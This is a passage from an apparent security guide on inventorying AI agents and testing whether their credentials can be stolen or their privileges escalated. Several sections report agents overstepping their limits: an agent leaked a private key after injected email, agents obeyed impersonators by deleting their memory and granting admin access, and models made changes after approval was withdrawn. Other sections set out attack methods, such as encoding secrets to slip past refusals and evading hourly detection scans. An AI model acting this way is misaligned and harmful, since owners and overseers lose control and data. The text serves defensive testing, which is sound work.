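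Many ordinary programs also hold a connection and run commands, including the tools that install software packages, so a search for that combination would find them too. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically and differ only in their own identity or that of the service they contact. If a script sends requests to a language model and its twin sends them to a package index, a detector that uses only behaviour must flag both or neither. This argument applies only to exact twins. Real agents may differ from other automation in the timing of their traffic, and Canale and Soulis leave a detector based on timing to future work.

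The open-source program Agent Detector first identifies the service at the other end of a connection, using a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. Some providers reserve a range of network addresses for their API, which makes them easy to identify. For the others, the program checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the names of services it has looked up. If a process connects to a model and has also started a shell or interpreter, the program reports a probable agent. Other rules look for local models, MCP servers, automated browsers and settings that redirect model traffic to an unknown address. The program scans once an hour, does not read prompts or the contents of files, and blocks nothing. It shows users a notice about the company's policy, which they must acknowledge.

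Canale and Soulis evaluated it on one workstation. They wrote 12 synthetic agents that imitated the traces of real ones, mostly by contacting model services with invalid keys and running harmless commands. They also ran three non-agent AI components and nine benign workloads: three behavioural twins, five routine developer tasks, and a command loop that had inherited a model-service setting without using it. They ran everything five times as a standard user and five times as an administrator, and ran three simpler detectors for comparison. A detection counts in the table if it occurred in most of the five runs.

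| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with a secure web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a secure web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, standard user | 12 | 0 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation, as expected. Agent Detector's perfect score as a standard user is weaker evidence than it looks. It missed two agents in two runs each, finding an agent in 56 of 60 attempts. Canale and Soulis also corrected the program after seeing earlier results, so four of the agents and one benign workload are no longer independent tests. Although it raised no false alarms on nine workloads, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28%, even if those workloads are typical of what developers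 run.

The larger problem is timing. In the main evaluation, every scan ran within about half a minute of the agent's start, while the evidence was fresh. In a separate experiment, agents kept connections open to four providers without reserved addresses. After 295 seconds, no scan could identify the service, because its name had expired from the cache. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent.

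In another experiment, an agent contacted Anthropic's API every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls. Of 40 scans at random intervals, 15 found it (38%). At that rate, eight hourly scans would have a 98% chance of finding an agent that worked all day. If the agent ran for only ten minutes a day, the chance would be about 6% a day, or 72% over 20 working days. These estimates assume that the scans are randomly timed relative to the agent's schedule. A scan that always starts on the hour will never find an agent that only runs from 9:10 to 9:20.

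Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that ran inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. So an alert is a good reason to investigate, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a computer has no agents. Continuously logging new processes and name lookups should catch more short-lived agents, though Canale and Soulis did not test this.

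They also argue that unsanctioned tools could multiply. In their model, *X* is the number of unapproved tools, scripts and automations in a company:

*X* next month = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X* + *ρA*

Each month the company retires a share *δ* of its tools. A share *φ* of the tools are agents, each of which creates *σ* new tools a month, and *A* employees with unapproved agents create *ρ* each. If *σφ* is greater than *δ*, the number of tools grows exponentially. In one of the paper's examples, *σφ* is 0.10 and the company retires 5% of the tools a month, so growth never stops. If it retires 15%, the number settles at ten per employee.

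These values are illustrative. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*, the rate at which such tools create others without human involvement, and they do not claim that any company has passed the threshold. They do have evidence that agents make small tools easy to build and that agents act with their user's permissions. The exponential growth follows from the equation, which leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of useful tasks. The model is a reason to count how many unapproved tools appear and disappear each month, but it cannot forecast either number.

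### Naming owners and listing credentials

Each agent needs one named owner who knows what it is for and has the power to switch it off. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes a January 2026 survey in which 228 IT and security professionals reported fragmented ownership of how agents log in and what they can access. Aembit, which paid for the survey, sells access management for software. If an agent has no obvious owner, the best person to ask first is the one whose account it uses. If nobody claims it within, say, two weeks, the security team can suspend its credentials and see who reports a problem.

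The list of credentials should include every credential the agent can read, which is often more than anyone meant to give it. To find them, someone should search the agent's files, settings and stored memory using the agent's own permissions. The register should record where each credential is, what it allows and when it expires, but never the secret itself, because a register containing secrets would be a prime target for attackers.

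The list should make long-lived credentials easy to spot. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Strata, 44% of respondents said they "use or plan to use" static API keys for agents, and 43% said the same of usernames and passwords. These figures include planned use, so they do not show how many organisations rely on static keys today.

Shared credentials are a separate problem. In Postman's survey, as Pogorelec reports, three in ten respondents let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program. The share was higher, at 43.2%, among companies that design their APIs before the software around them, although these companies were also more likely to keep an inventory. They run more agents, which may be the reason. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) describes a survey by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, of 2,800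 security executives and practitioners in ten countries. In 53% of organisations, the logs record an agent's activity under a developer's identity or token, so an investigator can't easily tell the agent's actions from the developer's. Giving each agent its own identity solves this. Until every agent has one, the register should list every person, agent and program that uses each credential.

### Computing reach

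The reach of an agent *a* combines three sets of actions:

reach(*a*) = the actions *a* is permitted to take
∪ the actions allowed by every credential *a* can read
∪ the reach of every agent that acts on *a*'s requests

The symbol ∪ merges the sets, so an action that appears in several of them counts once. The last line makes the formula refer to itself, which causes an endless loop if two agents instruct each other. A search avoids this. It starts a list with the agent in question, then keeps adding agents that act on requests from a listed agent, or that a listed agent could instruct using a credential it can read, until there are none left to add. The reach is everything the listed agents can do with their own permissions and the credentials they can read.

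A help-desk system, for example, might have four agents. The orchestrator gives work to the other three and has 4 permitted actions, such as assigning a task and closing a request. The mail reader has 6, the ticket writer has 10, and the account administrator has 20, including password resets. No two agents share an action, and none can read another's credentials.

The mail reader can take only 6 actions itself and instructs no other agents, but its reach is 6 + 4 + 10 + 20 = 40 actions if the orchestrator accepts its summaries without checking them. The orchestrator uses those summaries to decide what to do next. An attacker who has taken over the mail reader can therefore have it report that an employee needs a password reset, and the orchestrator will pass the job to the account administrator.

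This link is easy to overlook because it runs against the official chain of command. It is probably common, since Chu observed that few agents mark tool output as untrusted. The fourth step of the inventory should therefore include every agent that relies on another agent's output, whether that output arrives in a message, a shared file or a shared memory.

Changes to the system alter the result as follows:

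| Arrangement | Mail reader's reach |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator takes no action on the mail reader's word | 6 |
| The orchestrator believes the mail reader | 40 |
| As above, but the account administrator no longer accepts requests from the orchestrator | 20 |
| As above, but the ticket writer can read the account administrator's API key | 40 |

In the last arrangement, the company has cut the link to its most powerful agent, but this doesn't help because the attacker can still go through the ticket writer and use the key. Someone who reviewed only the messages between agents, or only the stored keys, would miss this.

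The number of actions is a rough measure of danger. One password reset can do more harm than ten ways of editing a ticket, so the register should list the actions as well as count them. If the account administrator sees the new password after a reset, it can gain the access of any employee whose password it can reset, so the inventory should treat those employees' credentials as readable. The figure of 40 assumes the system sends the new password directly to the employee.

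Reach is a sensible guide to what to test first, although it describes the worst case, and an orchestrator that usually questions odd requests would make a real attack harder. The orchestrator and the mail reader both have a reach of 40, but the mail reader should be tested first because it reads messages from strangers.

### What to record and how often to repeat it

The entry for the mail reader might look like this:

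| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Summarises support email; the help-desk manager, with a named deputy |
| Where it runs and what starts it | The company's cloud account; each new email |
| Untrusted content it reads | Email and attachments from anyone |
| Permitted actions | Six, listed by name |
| Credentials it can read | One refresh token for the support mailbox, its location and its expiry date |
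| Agents that act on its requests or output | The orchestrator |
| Reach | 40 actions, with the date of the calculation |
| Last use and next review | Yesterday; 1 March |

The owner should update the entry whenever the agent gets a new tool, credential or connection to another agent. A single new connection can change the reach of several agents, so the company should recompute every agent's reach each time. Once a week, a program can compare the register with the current service accounts and OAuth grants and report any differences. A full review with the owners every three months is a reasonable start, but the company should hold reviews more often if the weekly comparison keeps finding differences. Agents that other agents create at run time may exist for only seconds, so the platform has to register them automatically.

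The date of last use matters because dormant agents keep their credentials and their access to company systems, as Pogorelec (2026) warns in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security had a formal process for decommissioning agents. If an agent has done nothing for 90 days, its owner should explain why it is still needed or retire it and revoke its credentials.

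## Testing whether an agent's credentials can be stolen

The register shows which credentials an agent can read and where they are. For each one, a theft test should establish whether an attacker can get a copy and whether that copy works on the attacker's own machine. Testers should report leakage, in which the credential has left the place where it is kept, separately from usable theft, in which a service also accepts the copy, because different controls prevent them.

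### Seven places where credentials leak

Two places in the table below may be unfamiliar. Environment variables are settings that the operating system gives a program when the program starts, and developers often put keys in them. A cloud metadata service is an internal address where programs on a rented machine can look up details about that machine, including a temporary token for its service account.

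| Place | How a credential leaks | How to check | What removes the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's context | The agent repeats it in a reply, a web form or a tool request | Search everything the model receives during normal tasks | Let the runtime add the credential after the model has written the request |
| Memory | The agent saves a key in its notes, and a later session or a sub-agent reads it | Complete a task that involves a decoy, then search the memory and start a new session | Remove secrets before anything enters memory, and delete old entries |
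| Configuration files | The agent, a plugin or an outsider with access to the control panel opens the file | Try to open each file with the agent's permissions, then with a plugin's | A secret manager or the operating system's keychain, with strict file permissions |
| Environment variables | Programs that the agent starts usually inherit them | Start a harmless program through the agent and see which variables it receives | Pass each program only the variables it needs |
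| Logs | The runtime records whole requests, including the token | Search the logs after successful and failed requests | Remove secrets before writing the log, and limit who can read it |
| Tool responses | The agent fetches a document, message or error report that contains a key | Put decoys in material the agent can search | Delete keys from shared material, and narrow what the agent can search |
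| Cloud metadata service | Code on the agent's machine requests the service account's token | Make the same request from the place where the agent runs code | Block the address there, and give the machine's account few permissions |

Configuration files are a common weak point. Developers often keep keys in them for convenience, even though secure stores exist, according to the MITRE ATLAS entry reproduced in PromptRiskDB. The Cloud Security Alliance's threat model of OpenClaw, the agent framework that Cai and colleagues tested, describes OAuth tokens and API keys stored unencrypted in a folder that other users of the same computer may be able to read. It recommends using the operating system's keychain instead. The keychain protects credentials from other users, but not from an agent that can request any entry in it.

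Attackers can also steal the same keys through plugins. *Trust No Skill* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a plugin runs with the agent's privileges and can read its environment variables. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counts more than 127 OpenClaw plugins that request private keys or passwords, including the master passwords of password managers. These secrets then go straight into the agent's runtime. Straiker, an AI security company, extracted API keys from a file of environment variables in its own test installation. It also found public OpenClaw dashboards where anyone could read the agent's logs.

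An agent's memory can prolong a brief exposure of credentials. MITRE (2026) found that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, commands from users and output from plugins in the same way, with no expiry date and no record of how far to trust each item. A key that a user pasted in January could still be in memory in June, along with an attacker's instruction to send it somewhere.

Testers can easily overlook tool responses, because the credentials in them often belong to someone else. An agent that searches the company's chat may find a database password that an engineer posted two years ago. That password may give the agent far more access than anyone intended.

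### Unit 42's tests on a stock assistant

Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated two such thefts in 2025. It built an investment assistant from three agents: an orchestrator that talked to customers, a news agent that read websites, and a stock agent that managed portfolios and ran Python code to draw charts. The code ran in a container, an environment partly closed off from the host machine.

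Developers often share a host folder with the container to exchange files, and the folder sometimes contains credentials by mistake. Unit 42 played a customer who asked the assistant to search the folder and return what it found. Because many models refuse to print secrets, the customer also told the agent to encode the output to disguise them. In another attack, the customer had the code tool request the service account's token from the metadata service. Google's version of this service accepts only requests with a special header, which an attacker who controls the code can add. With the token, the attacker could impersonate the agent and perhaps attack the rest of the cloud account.

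In both cases the attacker was a user of the assistant, so testers should treat the chat window, like web pages and email, as a source of untrusted content.

Unit 42 built the assistant in two frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, with the same instructions, models and tools, and ran nine attacks on each version. (Kumar and colleagues later used the AutoGen version as their stock adviser.) Unit 42 concluded that most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools rather than from the frameworks. That conclusion is convincing for the two credential thefts, because code that can open a folder can read the keys in it, whichever framework started the code. But the comparison covers only two frameworks and gives no success rates, so it cannot show that the choice of framework never matters. The framework did matter for the memory inheritance that Cai and colleagues found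 in OpenClaw.

A company with this problem should therefore fix the design before considering a change of framework. Unit 42 recommends sharing only specific folders with the container, keeping temporary files in memory, and blocking the container's access to the metadata service and other internal addresses. All three measures work even when an attacker fully controls the model.

### Running the decoy test

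The test has five steps, all in an isolated copy of the system:

1. Plant a different decoy credential in each of the seven places.
2. Check that the alarms and searches can detect a decoy that leaves.
3. Run ordinary tasks without any attack.
4. Run realistic tasks that include untrusted content.
5. Try each type of credential from another machine.

The decoys should be tokens and keys that the copy's own services issue for empty test accounts, with the same lifetimes and restrictions as the real ones. A made-up string would be enough to detect a leak, but no service would accept it, so testers could not learn whether a stolen decoy works. Each place needs a different decoy so that testers can tell where a leaked one came from. The names should look ordinary, since a model may be less careful with a key called "example".

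To check the detectors, the testers send a decoy out of the system themselves, once in plain form and once encoded. The search should cover common encodings and fragments of, say, 12 characters, because a search for the exact key alone would have missed Unit 42's encoded output. No search can cover every disguise, so the testers should also read a sample of what arrives at their receiving server. The alarm on a decoy's use adds some protection, but it goes off only once the thief tries the credential.

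The tasks without an attack show how far credentials spread during ordinary work. Testers might have the invoice agent process a month of invoices, answer questions about them and recover from several failed logins. The failed logins matter because error reports often contain the whole failed request, including any credentials in it. If a decoy moves from a configuration file to a log that 40 people can read, it has leaked, even though it never left the company.

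The fourth step is to send attacks through every channel the agent normally reads. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* describes a demonstration by Matvey Kukuy, the head of Archestra.AI. He sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to OpenClaw and then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent gave him a private key from the computer it ran on. Tests should include routine requests like checking mail, because real users make them every day.

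Most trials should start from a fresh copy, so that one attack does not affect the next. Some should keep the agent's memory over several sessions, because an injected instruction may take effect only later. Testers should count trials separately for each place where credentials are kept. If 299 emails ask for a configuration file and none succeeds, the result does not show whether credentials can be stolen from the metadata service.

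### Recording leakage and usable theft

Finally, the testers copy each decoy to a machine outside the agent's network that has none of the agent's other files. They use it for one harmless request, such as listing an empty mailbox. They try again after the credential should have expired, and once more after revoking it. A sender-constrained token should fail on the first attempt, and a short-lived one after its expiry. They should test a refresh token both with and without the application's secret, since an attacker may have stolen the token but not the secret.

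The results of 300 trials might look like this, in an invented example:

| Credential | Leaks | Did the copy work on another machine? |
|---|---|---|
| API key for a language model | 6 | Yes, with no expiry date |
| OAuth access token | 9 | Yes, for up to one hour |
| OAuth refresh token | 3 | No, because the application's secret had not leaked |
| Sender-constrained token | 4 | No |

Of the 22 leaks, 15 gave the attacker a working credential. The access token leaked most often, but the API key is the more urgent problem because a thief can use it until somebody notices. The other seven leaks also need attention because the three refresh tokens among them may start to work if the application's secret leaks later.

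Measuring leakage takes many trials, like any test of a model's behaviour, but a few attempts per credential type usually show whether a service accepts a copy.

A flaw in early versions of OpenClaw shows how serious the theft of a working credential can be. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that a victim who clicked on a malicious link could lose the token for OpenClaw's gateway, the program that controls the agent, within milliseconds, giving the attacker full control of the gateway. According to MITRE, the attacker could then turn off requests for user confirmation and run commands directly on the host machine. The university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation, but advised anyone who had visited untrusted sites with a vulnerable version to replace their credentials. Stolen tokens can also give access to other systems, as in the Salesloft Drift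 theft of 2025, when attackers used a chat product's tokens to read its customers' data.

A finding of credential theft should explain how the attacker got the token as well as what it allowed. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, complains in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* about security reports that amount to "if I already have the token I can do bad things". He is right that such reports are incomplete, because a working token is not a flaw in itself.

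### What the OpenClaw figures mean

OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026, and its users connected it to their email, chat accounts and files. Microsoft's June 2026 update reports that over 1,800 exposed instances leaked API keys and credentials within the first week, that 336 plugins were malicious, and that an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. It does not name the audits. Published accounts broadly support these claims, but each figure needs a qualification.

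OpenClaw's control panel was exposed because it accepted any connection from the same computer without a password. Many users had put the panel behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on. The proxy ran on the same computer, so OpenClaw treated every stranger's request as local. HackingPassion, a personal blog, reports that the project made authentication mandatory on 29 January.

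VentureBeat attributes the figure of 1,800 only to "security researchers scanning the internet". The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) repeats the figure in an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it doesn't independently confirm it. HackingPassion credits the scan to Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security firm Dvuln, and describes the 1,800 as control panels he found. By this account, eight were completely open, 47 had working authentication and the rest were somewhere in between. But VentureBeat reports that O'Reilly's search returned hundreds of results, and that the eight open panels were among those he examined by hand. MITRE also puts the number of exposed panels in the "hundreds".

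Much of the confusion comes from the word "exposed". Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* distinguishes panels that are reachable from the internet, those that a search engine can recognise, and those that anyone can open without a password. Only the last kind reveals its keys to anyone who connects. Among the broader counts, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* tracked growth from about 1,000 visible instances to over 21,000 in less than a week, and Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, observed more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. The count of installations with no authentication is much smaller, with Kaspersky mentioning another researcher who found nearly a thousand.

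It is safest to conclude that at least eight instances, and possibly about a thousand, were open to anyone. This harmed their owners. O'Reilly found Anthropic API keys, Telegram bot tokens, Slack credentials and months of private conversations. None of these accounts identifies a scan that found keys leaking from 1,800 instances, so a tester should not use that number to estimate how often agents leak keys.

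The counts of malicious plugins, which OpenClaw's users call skills, vary even more. eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* reports that Koi Security audited the official plugin site and traced 335 of the malicious plugins to a single campaign, the closest match to Microsoft's 336. OpenSourceMalware counted 386 in one wave between 31 January and 2 February, after a wave of 28. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, found far fewer.

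| Audit | Plugins examined | Malicious or suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 "likely malicious" (1.9%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 | 2,490 flagged for review (5.0%) |

These percentages measure different things. Wu and colleagues compared what each plugin claimed to do with what its code and instructions did, and flagged combinations such as reading a secret and then sending data out. Silent credential theft was one of two patterns that together made up 88% of these combinations. The flags are a classifier's predictions, and nobody confirmed them by running the plugins. The method can also miss code that hides its purpose until it runs.

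All the audits found plugins that steal credentials, but many did not need to deceive a model. According to a researcher quoted in The Hacker News (2026), plugins posing as cryptocurrency trading tools persuaded users to run malicious commands. The malware then took exchange API keys, SSH credentials (used to log in to other computers) and browser passwords. A decoy test that only sends emails to the agent would miss this attack, so the testers should also install a harmless test plugin and see which decoys it can read. The company should review every plugin before installing it, however popular it is. HackingPassion reports that O'Reilly inflated the download count of a harmless plugin to over 4,000, after which developers in seven countries installed it.

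The figure of 512 vulnerabilities is the weakest guide to actual danger. According to Kaspersky, the audit took place in late January and classed eight of the vulnerabilities as critical. *Second security audit (Medium article)*, an unsigned analysis on GitHub, traces the number to a report called Argus, which was produced with automated scanners and AI. It concludes that none of the eight critical findings could be exploited as described. The analysis relies partly on AI reviews of the code, so it is not conclusive. However, scanners often report suspicious code that other protections make harmless. Microsoft counts the flaw in the gateway among the 512, but the University of Toronto says researchers at DepthFirst discovered it. Microsoft may have merged two separate findings.

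According to Steinberger, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The project closed 746 as invalid and published 535. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. The project was judging reports about its own software, so it had a reason to be strict. Even so, its maintainers accepted almost five vulnerabilities a day, which is a lot for software that holds so many keys.

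### Resale of stolen access to AI models

An API key for a language model can be worth stealing even if it gives no access to private data. A thief can sell access to the model and send the buyers' requests through the victim's account. The victim pays the bill, and if a buyer uses the model for an attack, the provider's records show the victim's account as the source.

CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) summarises a case from September, investigated by Unit 42, in which attackers used AI agents to exploit APIs, collect secrets and take over systems for building software and running AI. The campaign took less than ten hours, compared with about two weeks for a human red team, so an alarm that went unread for twelve hours overnight would be too late.

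A theft test should therefore include a decoy key for the model provider and measure how long a person takes to respond when someone uses it. The real key should have a spending limit close to the agent's normal use. If the invoice agent spends about $20 a day, a daily limit of $50 leaves room for a busy day and makes the key much less valuable to a reseller. If the provider allows it, the company should also restrict the key to its own network addresses.

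### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

Some developers put a key in the agent's prompt and instruct the agent never to reveal it. This is weak protection because, as David C argues, a model cannot reliably tell its developer's commands from an attacker's text. The instruction also has to work for every output, including translations, web addresses and code, and an attacker can keep trying until it fails once.

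Unit 42 wrote stricter prompts for its stock assistant and recommends them as one layer of defence, but warns that advanced injections could still get past them. Filters that scan the output for secrets also help, but have the same problem with disguised text.

Giving the model only a reference to the key is safer. To pay an invoice, for example, the agent writes a request that names "the billing key", and the runtime inserts the real key just before sending the request. An attacker who persuades the model to reveal everything in its context can't get the key this way, because it isn't there. Steinberger reports that OpenClaw has moved from "please be careful" towards such references, to keep credentials out of prompts, logs and transcripts.

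For this to work, the runtime must attach the billing key only to requests for the billing service. Otherwise, an attacker could have the agent send a request to a hostile server, which would receive the key. The runtime should also remove the key from responses and error messages before the model reads them. It should run under a separate account from the agent, because an agent with a command line could otherwise read the key from the runtime's files or memory. Testers can check these protections by putting a decoy key in the runtime's store and trying to steal it by each of these routes.

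References do not stop an attacker from misusing a key through the agent. A malicious invoice could still cause the agent to request a payment, and the runtime would add the billing key as usual. But the attacker has no copy of the key to sell or use elsewhere, and can no longer use it through the agent once the owner switches the agent off.

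## Testing whether delegation lets an attacker gain privileges

An attacker who cannot copy an agent's key can still try to make the agent use it for them. They have more ways to do this in a system with several agents, because an agent that reads strangers' email can often ask a more powerful agent to act. A privilege test checks whether such requests give the attacker any privilege that the user or parent agent did not delegate.

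### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

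The code that wrote the output was correct until the staff added the permission. As Hardy explains, the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, but no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using. Blocking the name of the billing file would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had a right to write there. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

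Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which identifies a file and carries permission to use it. To receive debugging output, the user gives the compiler a capability for the chosen file. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for writing to it, and so can't give the compiler one.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) restates the problem for agents. If *R* is the set of permitted accesses, an agent is a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a user and

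(user, resource) ∉ *R*, but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

For example, an employee asks an assistant to show everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant is, because it also does administrative work there.

With prompt injection, the request comes from someone who, unlike that employee, isn't a logged-in user. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without specifying that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can identify the calling agent but can't trace the request back to a stranger's email.

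The problem is harder to test in agents than it was at Tymshare. The compiler would have made the same mistake every time, whereas a model's response depends on the wording and can vary between attempts. The authority also passes through several people, agents and services, and its limits can get lost at any step. Decoy credentials don't help much because the agent acts with its own credential and, as *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) points out, only the use is unintended.

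### Four routes to extra privilege

In the help-desk system described earlier, a mail reader summarises messages for an orchestrator, which gives work to a ticket writer and an account administrator. An attacker who can only send email to the system could gain privileges by any of four routes.

| Route | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of legitimate authority | An email asks for an employee's password reset, and the account administrator, which may reset any password, does it | The service checks the rights of the person who asked as well as the agent's |
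| Leftover permission | The account administrator gets the right to change payroll access for one staff transfer and still has it the next day | The platform ties the permission to the task, and the service checks it at the moment of the change |
| False claim of role | The mail reader's summary states that a security manager approved the request, and the orchestrator acts on it | The orchestrator takes roles and approvals from authenticated records, never from text |
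| Permitted calls that add up | Several routine account changes together hand an employee's account to the attacker | A monitor checks each call against what the agents have already done |

Real attacks may combine these routes, but each needs its own test because the controls differ. For example, withdrawing a temporary permission on time does not prevent a password reset that the account administrator is always allowed to perform.

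### Permissions that outlast their approval

An agent often reads an approval some time before acting on it, and the owner may withdraw the approval in between. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the user could not see. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. For example, an agent might run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it.

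Santos-Grueiro then gave five models 18 tasks and told them they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority.

| Model | No warning | Told of the change | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
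| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked the remaining runs. The "no warning" column is not a fair test of judgement, since in 22 of the 36 runs the models had no tool that could reveal the change. The stronger models respected a withdrawal once they knew of it. The last column is more worrying because most of them often failed to check. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12, and Qwen never did.

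The service that makes the change should therefore check the approval itself, in the same operation as the change. If the check comes earlier, the owner can withdraw the approval between the check and the change, which is how the unauthorised changes happened in Santos-Grueiro's experiments. Checking this late need not stop the work. In a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models tried 12 times to publish software after losing their approval. The service refused all 12 attempts, and in 11 cases the agent published to a test server for which it had separate permission, as its instructions allowed.

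### Agents that accept a false identity

In a system of agents, a claim about who is making a request can gain credibility as it passes between agents. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how the software that assembles an agent's context can present text from a tool as if it came from the user. An agent can also accept a stranger's claim without checking it.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed both obedience to strangers and mistaken identity. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, an email account, access to a Discord server and unrestricted command-line access. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

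Some researchers succeeded without pretending to be the owner. They asked both Claude agents to list, move and disclose files, and the agents complied with most requests even though their owner was not involved. When a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, a Kimi agent gave them a list of 124 emails, and then the contents of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another Kimi agent refused to give out a social security number in an email, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, it sent the text with the number included.

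In the clearest case of false identity, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent refused requests in the channel where the two had already talked, because the researcher's permanent user ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent accepted the display name as proof. It followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory and configuration, change its name and give the researcher administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. Software outside the model would be a safer place to compare the IDs, since the model might overlook the instruction.

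Another researcher gained lasting influence without impersonating anyone. The researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in memory, but could still edit the document. The researcher later added special days with their own rules, and on one of them the agent tried to get other agents to shut down. After the researcher added a list of banned members, the agent removed people from the server. A test should therefore check who can edit every document from which an agent takes its rules.

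The agents also resisted many attacks. One ignored instructions hidden in an image, encoded text and fake administrator tags. Another refused to alter email records directly on the server. Two agents rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they confirmed their decision by messaging the Discord account that the sender had described as stolen, a check that would have been useless if the story had been true.

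Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these weaknesses exist, which takes only one successful attack, and did not try to estimate how often the agents fail. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one found a method that worked, and the team did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The results can't be used to rank the two models, because their agents had different owners and faced different attacks. They also don't show how well technical controls work, because the agents had very few. A tester who wants a failure rate could repeat the private-channel attack with identical wording in, say, 60 new channels, each with a fresh copy of the agent.

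### Permitted calls that add up to a forbidden result

Chu calls the fourth route semantic privilege escalation. It occurs when an agent makes a series of tool calls *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *aₙ* such that

effect(*aᵢ*) is authorised for every *i*, but
effect(*a*₁ ∘ *a*₂ ∘ … ∘ *aₙ*) exceeds the intended scope

The symbol ∘ combines the calls, so the second line describes their joint effect. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the software or any call that a permission check would reject.

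Suppose the help desk's account administrator makes three calls after an email from a stranger:

1. It looks up which employees can open the payroll system, as it does for audits.
2. It changes the contact address of one of them, as it does when people move or switch providers.
3. It resets that employee's password, and the system sends the new one to the contact address.

The help desk makes each of these calls every week, but together they give the stranger access to payroll. A check that looks at one call at a time has no basis for blocking any of them, but a rule that prevents password resets for two days after a change of address would stop the third.

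The orchestrator can also create such a sequence without any injected text. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues describe attacks in which the orchestrator splits someone's ordinary-sounding business request into subtasks that are each harmless but together violate policy. If a different sub-agent handles each subtask, none of them has information about the whole request.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, measured how often an agent does this on a calendar task where the user had agreed to a limited amount of disclosure. An agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every call passed its own check. With a guard that compared each call with the purpose of the task, the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked total disclosure prevented all violations and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4,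 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

Some leaks get past even a guard that tracks the whole run. For example, an assistant may be allowed to tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. It reads the calendar, sees that the user is free at ten and eleven, and proposes one of those times. It offers ten if another slot holds an ordinary meeting, and eleven if that other slot holds a confidential interview. Both offers are allowed, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell from an offer of eleven that there is an interview.

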